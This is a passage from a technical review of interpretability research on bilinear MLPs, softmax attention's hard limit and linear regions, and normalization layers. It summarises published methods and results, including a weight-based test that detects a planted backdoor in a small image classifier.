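In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) applied this to image classifiers with one bilinear layer. For each MNIST digit, they plotted the eigenvectors for its output direction as images. Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues were large. The top eigenvectors for the digit 5 respond to its horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next ones to its lower curve. The strongest eigenvector of each digit had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between training runs, and keeping only a handful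 of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The plotted eigenvectors are clear only if the training images contain added noise. Without it, they concentrate on stray pixels near the edge, a sign of overfitting that is visible without running the model on any data.

A more demanding test came from a public interpretability challenge to work out how a classifier labels MNIST images. The classifier's hidden rule was to answer "true" if an image resembles either a particular image of a 1 or the negative of that image. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task and found a single large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector is the target image. A square suits this rule because (v·x)² is large both when x matches v and when x is its exact opposite. The method does not work on the challenge's original network, which is not bilinear.

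The language experiments used small transformers with bilinear MLPs and took output directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that express each of a model's activation vectors as a sum of a few features. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, one feature appears on words like "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" more likely. Judging by Q, the feature needs both a negation and a context that would otherwise lead to words such as "bad". Q's two outlying eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66, nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as they would be for a product of the input's components along two perpendicular directions. When the feature is active, the approximation from these two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.76 with the feature's true value.

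Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this example. Across all features in three models with up to 335 million parameters, one eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65 with a feature's value when the feature was active, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features. These are good results for so few directions, but a correlation of 0.65 accounts for only about 42% of the variance. The results also depend on the autoencoder. In one model, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error barely changed. Although analyzing the layer requires no data, interpreting it this way relies on features learned from data.

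### The cost of leaving out the activation

In Shazeer's comparison, the bilinear layer was slightly behind SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues measured the gap again in a six-layer model of about 30 million parameters (lower loss is better):

| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

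SwiGLU needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss. The two took about the same time to get there because the bilinear layer requires less computation, but a faster implementation of SwiGLU could make it quicker to train.

At a larger size, Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, trained four models of about 500 million parameters on web text and found bilinear and SwiGLU MLPs "basically the same". A model that also replaced softmax attention with a polynomial version needed about 4% more training batches to reach the same loss. Riggs estimates that the true effect of the attention change is between 15% worse and 10% better. In earlier runs near the size of GPT-2 Small, the polynomial models did much worse, perhaps because the training settings had been tuned for softmax attention. These results suggest that removing the activation function from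 a gated MLP does little harm to performance, at least up to half a billion parameters.

Further training can also make a trained SwiGLU model bilinear. Pearce and colleagues lowered the β of TinyLlama-1.1B's Swish gates from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens, then trained for another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 higher (roughly 5% higher perplexity) than in a copy that kept its Swish gates and had the same extra training, and the gap was still closing. They titled this experiment "Your transformer is secretly bilinear", which overstates the result because, as with the conversions to ReLU, recovery after further training is weak evidence about the original model. At β = 0, a gate with a pre-activation of −2 contributes −1 instead of −0.24, so training has to give the "off" neurons a new role. In the calculation with standard normal branches, the bilinear limit ½·a·u leaves 30% of a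 SwiGLU neuron's variance unexplained.

### Composition through depth

Stacking bilinear layers gives a polynomial whose degree can double with each layer, from 2 for one layer to 4 for two and 2^L for L layers, so 32 layers could reach a degree of about 4 billion. Stacking also means that the first layer's eigenvectors no longer contribute separate terms. If a second-layer term is λ(v·h)², where h is the first layer's output, then v·h is a weighted sum of squares, one for each eigenvector, and squaring that sum multiplies every pair of those squares together.

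In an earlier paper, *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), Pearce, Dooms and Rigg handled this by repeating the procedure. Each second-layer eigenvector serves as an output direction for the first layer and produces its own set of eigenvectors. This works for a two-layer MNIST model because each digit typically has one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue in the second layer. But the number of first-layer eigenvectors grows exponentially with depth. Twelve layers of width 768 would have about 4 × 10³⁴ of them, and Pearce et al. consider the method unlikely to be useful for very large models or realistic models with attention.

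Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) tried to analyse all layers jointly in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*. Their networks of up to four stacked bilinear layers classified the house numbers in SVHN with 83.8% to 86.5% accuracy, 1.5 to 2.2 points below ReLU networks of the same depth. For each connection between layers, their algorithm finds the directions that matter to the whole network. In a three-layer model, it could discard about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy.

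Analyzing the layers one at a time gave an effective dimension of about 100 between the second and third layers, while analyzing them jointly gave about 13. The joint analysis also showed that the first two layers are mostly linear, because about 90% of the weight in their interaction matrices multiplies an input by the constant that carries the bias. Dooms and colleagues could then trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the image almost as if the earlier layers were matrices. That shortcut depends on what this small network happened to learn, and they expect deeper models to be harder to interpret.

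Some questions about a deep bilinear model have exact answers even if nobody can read its polynomial. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, compute how similar two such models are as functions, using only their weights. Their method works layer by layer and never writes out the full tensor. In one test, they trained a one-layer SVHN classifier to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. Accuracy on clean images gave no sign of this backdoor. They scored each measure by how much more similar the checkpoints on one side of the change were to each other than to those on the other side:

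| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Direct comparison of the weights | 0.15 |
| Whole polynomial | 0.24 |
| Part of the polynomial for the digit 9 | 0.43 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond separated them even better, at 0.62, but this requires knowing the trigger in advance. The method also distinguished stages in the training of a two-layer, attention-only language model. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that it detects that a function has changed more reliably than it identifies the components responsible.

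This field is still small. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts three substantive works on interpretability, which it ranks among the least developed uses of tensors in language models. The larger obstacle is that the exact methods exclude most models in use, including those with SwiGLU. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use SwiGLU.

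Quadratics can approximate such models. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) fits quadratic features to the activations of language models. These features describe the activations but not how the MLP computes them. Belrose and Rigg derive formulas for the best quadratic approximation of a gated layer when its inputs are normally distributed, and the matrices of this approximation have eigenvectors, as those of a bilinear layer do. They tested quadratic approximations only on an ungated ReLU network for MNIST. For a SwiGLU neuron with independent standard normal branches, the best quadratic leaves 18% of the variance unexplained. How much it would leave unexplained in a trained SwiGLU layer is an open question.

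## Softmax attention and its hard limit

A transformer whose MLPs all used plain ReLU would still not be piecewise linear, because attention, like a gated layer, multiplies parts of its input together. Let x_1, …, x_N be the vectors that enter one attention head, one per token. The head computes three linear functions of each vector: a query q_i = W_Q x_i, a key k_j = W_K x_j and a value v_j = W_V x_j. It then combines them in three steps:

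s_ij = q_i·k_j / √d_k

α_ij = e^(s_ij) / Σ_l e^(s_il)

o_i = Σ_j α_ij v_j

Here d_k is the number of entries in a query, and in a language model the sums cover only the current and earlier tokens. The scores s_ij are products of queries and keys, so they are quadratic in the input. The softmax weights α_ij are smooth functions of the scores, and they multiply the values, which also depend on the input.

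Removing the softmax would not be enough to make attention piecewise linear. In *Attention is a smoothed cubic spline*, Lai, Lim and Liu (2024) replace the softmax with a ReLU on each score. A positive score is still a quadratic function of the input, and multiplying it by a value makes the output cubic. The pieces meet where a score is zero, which is usually a curved surface. With t such layers, the degree can reach 3^t, or 531,441 for 12 layers.

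Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that there is no limit on how fast attention's output can change when its inputs are unbounded. This is another reason attention cannot consist of finitely many affine pieces, because the steepest piece of a continuous function of that kind would set such a limit. For example, suppose three tokens are the single numbers 0, c and −c, and all the weight matrices equal 1. The first token attends equally to all three, and the slope of its output with respect to its own input is 1/3 + 2c²/3, which is 1 for c = 1 and 67 for c = 10.

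On bounded inputs, the slope does have an upper bound. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* reviews several formulas for this bound, which grows with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence. Because normalization keeps the inputs to attention bounded, the argument from unbounded slopes can't rule out exact linear regions in real models. The argument from analyticity still rules them out, since it also applies to softmax attention.

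### Linear for fixed weights

If the attention weights were constants, the output would be a weighted sum of linear functions, and so linear in the sequence. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write a whole layer with several heads this way:

o_i = Σ_h Σ_j α_ij^(h) W_O^(h) W_V^(h) x_j

Each head h multiplies every position's vector by a fixed matrix and sums the results using its attention weights. All of the nonlinearity is in those weights, just as all of a ReLU layer's nonlinearity is in which units are active.

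Attention's frozen map holds the attention weights at their current values. It reproduces the output exactly at the current input but leaves out the effect of the query, because the query acts only through those weights. For example, suppose the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) have values 4, 0 and −4, and the scores are not divided by √d_k. The query (2, 0.5) then has scores of 2, 0.5 and −2.5, which give weights of 0.810, 0.181 and 0.009 and an output of 3.205. If the query's second entry rises to 0.8, the output falls to 3.030. The frozen map still predicts 3.205, while the tangent map predicts 3.050.

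### One query and fixed keys

Attention comes closest to having linear regions when each query attends only to its top-scoring key. Dividing every score by a temperature τ before the softmax lets us approach this case gradually. Ordinary attention has τ = 1. As τ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the top-scoring key, and the output becomes that key's value. With two keys, the first has weight σ((s_1 − s_2)/τ), so this limit turns a sigmoid into a step, as sharpening a SiLU gate does.

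Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, work out the geometry of this hard limit. Hold the keys and values fixed and let only the query q vary. Key j beats key l when

q·(k_j − k_l) > 0

which holds on one side of a hyperplane. Key j wins overall where it beats each of the others, so its cell is an intersection of half-spaces, a convex polyhedron. Inside the cell the output is v_j, whatever the exact query.

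The cells form a power diagram, a partition in which each point belongs to the site with the smallest squared distance minus a weight. Expanding the square shows why:

‖q − k_j‖² − ‖k_j‖² = ‖q‖² − 2q·k_j

The term ‖q‖² is the same for every key, so the key with the largest score is the one with the smallest left-hand side. Each site's weight is the squared length of its key, which favours long keys. If all keys have the same length, the weights cancel and the key nearest the query has the largest score.

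In the example, the first key has the highest score where q1 > q2 and 2q1 + q2 > 0, a wedge that contains (2, 0.5). A fourth key at (0.2, 0.1) would never have the highest score, even for a query at that same point, because it lies inside the triangle formed by the other three. Each cell is a cone with its tip at the origin because multiplying a query by a positive number multiplies all its scores by that number, which leaves the highest-scoring key unchanged.

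A head in the hard limit differs from a ReLU layer at the boundaries between regions. A ReLU layer's output is continuous there, but this head's output is 4 throughout the first key's wedge and jumps to 0 at the boundary with the second key's wedge. The head is exactly linear, and even constant, within each region, but it is not piecewise linear in the usual sense, which requires continuity.

### Keys that change with the input

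In self-attention the keys and values come from the same sequence as the query. Writing M for W_QᵀW_K, token i prefers token j to token l when

x_iᵀ M (x_j − x_l) > 0

Every term on the left multiplies an entry of x_i by an entry of x_j or x_l, so the boundary is quadratic in the sequence. Inside a cell, the output is W_V x_j, which is linear.

These cells need not be convex. Suppose a token x attends to one of two others, a or b, where all three are single numbers and all weights are 1. It attends to a when x(a − b) > 0, so its output is max(a, b) for positive x and min(a, b) for negative x. At (x, a, b) = (3, 1, 0) and at (−1, 0, 3) it attends to a, but at the midpoint, (1, 0.5, 1.5), it attends to b. The boundary in this example consists of the planes x = 0 and a = b. When tokens are longer vectors, the boundary is generally curved.

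The boundaries remain at most quadratic as layers are added. If the MLPs use ReLU and there is no normalization, then within one cell of the earlier blocks, every token's vector is an affine function of the original sequence. The next block's scores are products of two such functions, so they are also quadratic. A hard-attention transformer of this kind is therefore affine in each cell at any depth. In the ReLU attention that Lai and colleagues study, by contrast, the degree of the pieces triples with every layer.

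### Counting the regions

Su and Liu count the linear regions of a deep transformer in the hard limit. They let the vector of one token vary and hold the keys of its context fixed, so the boundaries stay flat. For N tokens, H heads per block, L blocks and vectors of dimension d, the largest possible number of regions grows as

N^(min(H, d−1)·L)

The constant in front depends on the size of the network but not on N.

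The shape of the cells determines the exponent. Each head picks one of N keys, so the H heads of a block can make at most N^H joint choices. Some of these choices may be impossible, because the cells are cones and the length of the query does not affect which key a head picks. Only d − 1 dimensions are left to divide, so the growth is at most N^(d−1). Each further block can subdivide the existing regions in the same way. Su and Liu construct a network that achieves this growth. Attention moves a small box from each cell to a common location, the MLP expands the box to its original size, and the next block divides it again.

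In practice d is much larger than H, so the exponent is the total number of heads. A network with the shape of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 heads in each of 12 blocks, would have an exponent of 144. Doubling its context length would multiply the maximum number of regions by 2^144, or about 2 × 10^43.

The limit of d − 1 matters only for very small models, and one of the paper's illustrations does not account for it. The illustration gives 6, 36 and 216 cells for one, two and three heads, with six keys per head in three dimensions. Three such partitions can form at most 92 cells when they overlap in three dimensions, by Euler's formula for maps on a sphere. The figure of 216 would be right in a higher dimension.

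The result assumes that the MLPs use ReLU, the temperature is zero, and the model has no normalization, which is not piecewise linear. The upper bound also assumes that no boundary condition degenerates on a whole region. The formal model uses auxiliary values that change exponentially as the temperature falls to obtain a continuous function. Su and Liu present this as an algebraic device, since the values of a standard transformer don't depend on temperature.

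Holding the context fixed is fairly realistic in a language model, because earlier tokens don't attend to later ones, so changing the last token leaves all the earlier keys and values unchanged. But the last token also attends to itself. Its own key changes with it, which makes its score for itself quadratic, so some of the boundaries can still be curved.

The count describes what the best choice of weights could achieve. Trained transformers may well stay far below it, as ReLU networks do.

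### From the hard limit back to softmax

Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the top-scoring key is the same at every temperature. The boundaries of the power diagram therefore still mark where the top-scoring key changes in ordinary attention. Unlike in the hard limit, the output varies within each cell because the other keys keep some weight.

Su and Liu bound the resulting error. Suppose the winning key i leads every other key by at least a margin δ, and let D be the largest distance between v_i and any other value. The weight of each losing key is at most e^(−δ/τ) times that of the winner. There are N − 1 losing keys, and each moves the output by at most its weight times D, so

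‖output − v_i‖ ≤ D(N − 1)e^(−δ/τ)

The table gives the factor that multiplies D:

| Number of tokens N | δ/τ = 5 | δ/τ = 10 | δ/τ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.0045 | 0.00003 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 | 0.045 | 0.0003 |
| 100,000 | 674 | 4.5 | 0.031 |

The output is a weighted average of the values, so its distance from v_i cannot exceed D. The bound is therefore uninformative when its factor is above 1, as it is for 1,000 tokens at a margin of 5. Guaranteeing an error below 1% of D requires a margin of about 11.5 for 1,000 tokens and 16.1 for 100,000. At a margin of 11.5, the highest-scoring token has about 100,000 times the weight of the next highest.

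The bound allows for the worst case, in which all the losing keys tie for second place. If most of them score much lower, the actual error is smaller. The error is at most D times the total weight of the losing keys, which one can read directly from a running model.

Su and Liu also bound the slope of the output with respect to the query. If K is the largest distance between the winning key and any other key, the slope is at most 2DK(N − 1)e^(−δ/τ)/τ. Far from ties, the softmax output is therefore close to v_i and changes little with the query. They state explicitly that softmax attention is still not piecewise affine at any temperature above zero.

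The bounds cover a single attention layer with given queries, keys and values. In a deep model, errors can build up from block to block, as they do when MLPs are replaced, and a later block may then select different keys.

### How concentrated attention is in trained models

Researchers who want to speed up attention have often found that a small share of the context holds most of the weight. For contexts of 4,000 tokens, *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) found that only a small number of keys hold 75% of the last token's attention, especially in deeper layers. In *Kascade* (2025), the top 256 keys hold 95% of the attention in almost all layers and heads. Its method keeps full attention in the first layer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also answered questions that require combining several documents as accurately with only each query's top 2.5% of keys as with full attention.

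This is good evidence that attention is sparse, but the hard limit keeps only one key rather than 256. With a fixed context, the queries that share the same set of top keys would still form a polyhedral cell, since each key in the set must score higher than every key outside it. Within a cell, though, the output would be a softmax average over the chosen keys, which varies smoothly with the query.

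The number of keys a head needs also varies enormously. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, studied two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, concentrating on "retrieval heads", which find related text far back in the context. The table shows how many tokens three of these heads needed to cover 90% of their attention:

| Head | 32K context | 64K context | 128K context |
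|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 43, head 31 | 55 | 21 | 42 |
| Layer 2, head 19 | 4,540 | 10,468 | 9,858 |
| Layer 24, head 25 | 13,836 | 24,621 | 39,614 |

How concentrated attention is depends on the query as well as the head. When a query had to find a single planted fact, two tokens held 96.6% of the attention. For the word "Galápagos" in a long passage, it took about 8,000 tokens to account for 90% of the attention. Even the first case may be far from the hard limit. If the two tokens have similar weights, the margin between them is close to zero, and picking one discards half of the information.

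Zhou and colleagues treat only about 15% of heads as retrieval heads. The rest mostly attend to nearby tokens or to the start of the text, so the most diffuse rows of the table may not be typical. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) similarly finds that some heads concentrate their attention for every query, while others concentrate it for some queries and spread it out for others.

Averages over all heads can be misleading because many heads give most of their weight to the first token, whatever it is, a pattern known as an attention sink. The entropy of attention is low when a few tokens hold most of the weight. Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured an average entropy of 1.21 in Llama-3.1-8B, about the same as an even split among three tokens (assuming natural logarithms). Without the first token, the average was 2.61, about the same as an even split among 14.

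The sink also shows why the hard limit can be inaccurate even when the weights are concentrated. In the same model, the first token received 71% of the attention on average but contributed only 14% of the output, measured along the output's direction. Its value vector is short and tends to point away from the others. In the hard limit, a head with a strong sink would return only that short vector and lose the contributions of the other tokens, which make up most of the output. The paper gives identical figures for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which may be a copying error, but the pattern also holds in the 1-billion-parameter model, where the figures are 63% and 24%.

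For a head that spreads its attention, the high-temperature limit can be a better guide than the hard limit. In the high-temperature limit, every token has weight 1/N and the output is the average of the values, which is linear in the whole sequence and has no boundaries. If all of a query's scores lie within 0.1 of each other, each weight is within about 11% of 1/N. A head that gives 90% of its weight to a few thousand related tokens out of 35,000 fits neither limit. A GELU neuron has a similar pair of limits, a/2 at high temperature and ReLU at low temperature.

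### Approximating piecewise linear functions

Conversely, Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026) prove in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks* that transformers can approximate any continuous piecewise linear function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. The proof uses maxout networks, in which each neuron outputs the largest of several affine functions. These networks can represent every continuous piecewise linear function exactly, and a transformer with three blocks can imitate one maxout layer.

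Attention supplies the maximum. Suppose a query attends to two tokens that hold the numbers a and b, with scores λa and λb, and the values are a and b themselves. The output is

b + (a − b)·σ(λ(a − b))

which is b plus Swish, with steepness λ, applied to a − b. In the hard limit this becomes b + ReLU(a − b), the larger of the two numbers. The error is at most 0.28/λ, the same as the gap between Swish and ReLU, so λ = 28 brings it down to 0.01. There is no jump at a tie because the two values are then equal. Gu and colleagues construct their networks in pairs, one with hard attention and one with scaled softmax, and the MLPs provide the affine steps between one maximum and the next.

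Lai and colleagues studied transformers whose attention uses ReLU in place of softmax. They showed that these transformers can exactly represent every continuous piecewise polynomial function, including every piecewise linear one, if a 1956 conjecture by Birkhoff and Pierce is true.

Ordinary transformers are still not piecewise linear. The approximation theorem establishes only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Increasing λ makes the approximation more accurate, but the softmax network is smooth at any finite λ. Similarly, polynomials can approximate any continuous piecewise linear function on a bounded interval, but no polynomial of degree two or higher is linear on any interval.

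## LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Hard attention gives exact linear cells only in a model without normalization. A standard transformer normalizes the residual stream before each attention layer and MLP, and again before computing the next-token scores. Each normalization divides the vector by a number that depends on the vector.

### Dividing by the length

For a vector x with d entries, the two common operations are

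RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/r, where r = √(‖x‖²/d)

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ)/σ + β

Here γ and β are learned vectors, μ is the mean of the entries of x, and σ is their standard deviation. Subtracting the mean, multiplying by γ and adding β are affine steps, so one can fold them into the neighbouring weight matrices, as *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* explains. This leaves only the division by σ. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) finds that in most widely used architectures the mean subtraction can move into earlier layers, which turns LayerNorm into RMSNorm.

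RMSNorm first rescales each vector onto a sphere of radius √d, keeping its direction, and then applies the factor γ (*Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, 2026). LayerNorm first projects each vector onto the hyperplane of mean-zero vectors and then rescales it onto a sphere in that hyperplane. The factor γ then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and β shifts it (*Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, 2024).

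No patch of this function is affine. Suppose x/r equals Ax + c on a small ball of inputs. Lengthening a vector without turning it leaves x/r unchanged, so Ax must be zero for every x in the ball, which makes A the zero matrix. The output would then be c throughout the ball, but vectors with different directions have different outputs. This argument works in two or more dimensions for RMSNorm and three or more for LayerNorm. Real implementations add a small constant ε inside the square root to avoid dividing by zero. That makes the function analytic, so the argument that ruled out affine patches for GELU applies here too.

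### The derivative sends the input to zero

Leaving γ aside and writing z = x/r for the normalized vector, the derivative of RMSNorm is

J = (1/r)(I − zzᵀ/d)

The second factor removes the part of a change that points along x, and the first divides what is left by r. Since zᵀx = rd, applying J to the input itself gives

Jx = (1/r)(x − rz) = 0

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, prove this without computing the derivative. Scaling the input doesn't change the output, so the rate of change in the direction of the input must be zero. (With ε in the formula, Jx is a fraction ε/r² of the output instead of exactly zero.)

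Multiplying the derivative J by the input x gives the whole output of a ReLU network without biases, but gives zero for normalization. The tangent map of normalization at x is J plus an offset, so the offset is the entire output z, and the map attributes none of the output to the input's entries. The frozen map holds r fixed and gives x/r exactly, with a separate share for each entry.

At the running example's input, (2, 0.5), r is 1.458 and z is (1.372, 0.343). The table compares the two maps' predictions for a small change in x2 and for a doubling of the whole vector:

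| Map at (2, 0.5) | Output at (2, 0.8) | Output at (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | (1.372, 0.549) | (2.744, 0.686) |
| Tangent | (1.324, 0.537) | (1.372, 0.343) |
| True output | (1.313, 0.525) | (1.372, 0.343) |

The frozen map is most wrong about changes in the length of x. In high dimensions, a change in a random direction is almost perpendicular to x, so with 768 dimensions the two maps' predictions typically differ by only about 4% of the predicted change. Even this small difference can matter, because it points along x and later layers may be very sensitive to that direction.

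The factor 1/r also matters because, as *Chaos in reason* (2026) observes, if one block lengthens the residual stream by some factor, the next normalization shrinks any disturbance by that same factor.

### What happens to a ReLU neuron's boundary

After normalization, a neuron's pre-activation is w·x/r + b. If b is zero, its sign is the sign of w·x, because r is always positive. The boundary is the same flat hyperplane through the origin as before, and each on/off pattern still corresponds to a polyhedral cone. What changes is the function inside the cone. For a ReLU MLP without biases it is

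W_out D W x / r

which is a fixed matrix times x, divided by the length. It would be linear but for that one scalar. In a ReGLU layer, the quadratic piece is divided by r².

With a bias, the neuron is on when

cos θ > −b / (‖w‖√d)

where θ is the angle between x and w. The "on" inputs form a round cone about the direction of w (or everything outside a cone around −w, if b is positive), and the boundary is curved in three or more dimensions. If the bias is larger in size than ‖w‖√d, the neuron is on for every input or for none.

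The second neuron of the running example has w = (1, 1) and b = −1, so with RMSNorm it is on when cos θ > ½, where θ is the angle between the input and w. This changes the region where a2 is positive from a half-plane to a 120° wedge around the direction (1, 1). The first neuron has no bias and keeps its half-plane. The four on/off patterns now divide the directions of the plane as follows: 105° for "on, on", 75° for "on, off", 15° for "off, on" and 165° for "off, off". The region where the second neuron is off is 240° wide, so it isn't convex.

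The curvature is less visible in a real model. With d = 768 and a bias of −‖w‖, the cone's half-angle is 87.9°, so its surface is nearly a flat hyperplane. But the bias still reduces the share of random directions that turn the neuron on from half to about 16%.

GPT-2 has biases in its MLPs and in LayerNorm, where β acts as one. Many current open-weight models, including Llama, Mistral, Qwen3 and Gemma, have no MLP biases and use RMSNorm, which has no β, as *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) points out. The surface where one of their gates changes sign is therefore exactly flat and passes through the origin, but a SiLU or GELU gate has no kink there.

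### Directions or polytopes

The polytope lens predicts that lengthening an activation vector can push it into a different polytope, where the network treats it differently. A post on an interpretability forum argued that this can't happen in the MLPs of GPT-2-style models. The post calls a set of vectors monosemantic if the MLP applies the same affine map to all of them. LayerNorm sends every vector with a given direction to the same point on a sphere, whatever its distance from the origin, so the MLP receives the same input each time. The direction is then monosemantic for that layer. (Opposite directions count as different, since they land on opposite sides of the sphere.)

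The post makes a geometric argument and reports no experiment on a trained model. In its example, the residual stream is three-dimensional, LayerNorm maps every vector to a circle, and the neurons' boundaries cut the circle into arcs. Each arc has its own affine map, so in higher dimensions the polytopes become patches on a sphere. The argument doesn't depend on ReLU. With GELU there are no exact patches, but two vectors in the same direction still give the same MLP output.

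This is correct, but it concerns the direction of the whole residual stream, and interpretability researchers usually want to know about one feature among many. A commenter objected that adding other features could push the normalized vector into another region, and the author agreed. In the running example, strengthening one feature can cross a boundary even with RMSNorm in front. One feature points along (1, 0), and another contributes (0, −1). When the first feature has strength 1, the sum is (1, −1) and the second neuron is off. When it has strength 4, the sum is (4, −1) and the second neuron is on.

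The commenter suggested that many other active features might act like random noise and cancel out. The author proposed gradually rotating a normalized vector towards a chosen direction and measuring how smoothly the MLP's output changes. This would be a good test of whether the polytopes matter in practice.

The argument also applies only to a single layer. The MLP adds its output m to the unnormalized stream x, so doubling x changes the sum from x + m to 2x + m. The new sum points in a different direction, so the next block receives a different input.

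A reader of the polytope lens paper asked whether LayerNorm should favour meaningful directions over meaningful polytopes. Black and colleagues thought the idea reasonable, though they had not considered LayerNorm much, and replied that a network can have both. If all the boundaries pass through the origin, every polytope is unbounded and the polytopes are in effect directions. They added that each layer is still nonlinear and that an explanation will probably have to account for that somewhere. The reader answered that looking for meaningful directions does not require the network to be linear, because a nonlinear layer can turn one set of meaningful directions into another.

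In a bias-free MLP with RMSNorm, the boundaries pass through the origin, so the regions are cones. Each cone contains a range of directions, though, and there are hardly fewer cones than there were polytopes. For 3,072 neurons and 768 inputs, making all the hyperplanes pass through the origin only halves the maximum number of regions. Treating polytopes as directions therefore removes the problem of input length, but there are still too many regions.

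### Fine-tuning the division away

If σ were the same for every token, LayerNorm would be affine. In GPT-2, σ varies fairly little, except at the first position and at end-of-text tokens, where it is much larger. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, used this to replace σ with a constant in GPT-2 Small. Replacing it in all layers at once broke the model irreparably, but replacing it one layer at a time, with a little fine-tuning after each step, worked. After about 500 million tokens, the loss on OpenWebText was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model fine-tuned the same way with LayerNorm intact. On a second dataset the gap was 0.05, which Heimersheim estimates corresponds to about a fifth of the model's parameters.

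*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* extended the method to the larger GPT-2 models, adding a penalty that keeps σ similar across positions. Kanavalau and colleagues instead fade out all the chosen normalizations together, by mixing each one with a fixed scaling whose share grows to 100%. The table gives losses on OpenWebText after fine-tuning:

| GPT-2 model | LayerNorm kept | Removed one at a time | Faded out, except the last | All faded out |
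|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

These increases in loss on familiar text are small, but on The Pile, a more varied collection, the XL model whose LayerNorms were removed one at a time had an average loss of 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a handful of sequences. Its median loss was close to the original model's. On the same data, Kanavalau and colleagues got a loss of 2.53 when they kept the final normalization and 2.65 when they removed it.

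They attribute the final normalization's special role to the zero derivative. While this normalization is in place, training can't lower the loss by making the last hidden vector longer. Without it, once the correct token has the highest score, lengthening the vector increases confidence and lowers the loss, so the scores keep growing. A penalty that holds the length near a fixed target prevents this. They also gradually removed normalization while training small models from scratch on children's stories. In models with up to 30 million parameters, the loss rose by 0.7% to 1.5% when only the final normalization was kept and by 0.8% to 1.8% when it was removed too. Nobody has shown that this works for models with billions of parameters.

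The models without LayerNorm can also be used to measure the error that freezing introduces. Direct logit attribution estimates how much an attention head adds to a token's score by holding the final LayerNorm's σ fixed. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* found that these estimates were off by 49% of the average true effect in the original GPT-2 Small, and had zero error in the model without LayerNorm. A small change in σ can cause errors this large. Suppose the rest of the stream gives a token a score of 15 and a head adds 0.2. If removing the head changes σ by 1%, the score moves by another 0.15, which the estimate misses.

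Attribution patching uses a model's derivatives (its tangent map) to predict the effect of replacing an activation. Removing LayerNorm left the errors in these predictions about as large as before, so most of them must come from attention and the MLPs rather than from LayerNorm's vanishing derivative, which researchers had blamed.

Removing LayerNorm also changes the model somewhat. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stays between 300 and 500. The three strongest entropy neurons lose all their effect, which supports Stolfo and colleagues' account of how such neurons work. The model's predictions become overconfident. Heimersheim leaves open whether findings about the altered model carry over to the original.

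None of this makes GPT-2 piecewise linear, since GELU and softmax attention remain. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) replaces both in a model the size of GPT-2 Small. It uses LeakyReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs where ReLU has zero slope, and sparsemax, a piecewise linear alternative to softmax that sets many attention weights to exactly zero. Turning all 25 LayerNorms into affine maps raised this model's loss from 3.197 to 3.206. An ordinary GPT-2 trained the same way had a loss of 3.134.

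Even this model isn't piecewise linear, because attention multiplies activations together. Somani got exact linear pieces only in a small circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark, where a fixed rule based on the tokens and their positions replaces the attention scores. A solver could then prove that the circuit is right on all 1,280 prompts in a chosen set, and that it stays right if every entry of the final vector changes by up to 0.01. This is an impressive guarantee for a very narrow task, but it applies to the circuit Somani built, not to the full model. The model had another route to the answer, since it still got 1,256 of the prompts right with the two relevant attention heads removed.

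### Designs without normalization

One can also train a model from the start with something else in place of normalization. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) left out LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation in small text classifiers, which made the layer affine. Accuracy was about the same, and the guarantees against altered inputs became much tighter.

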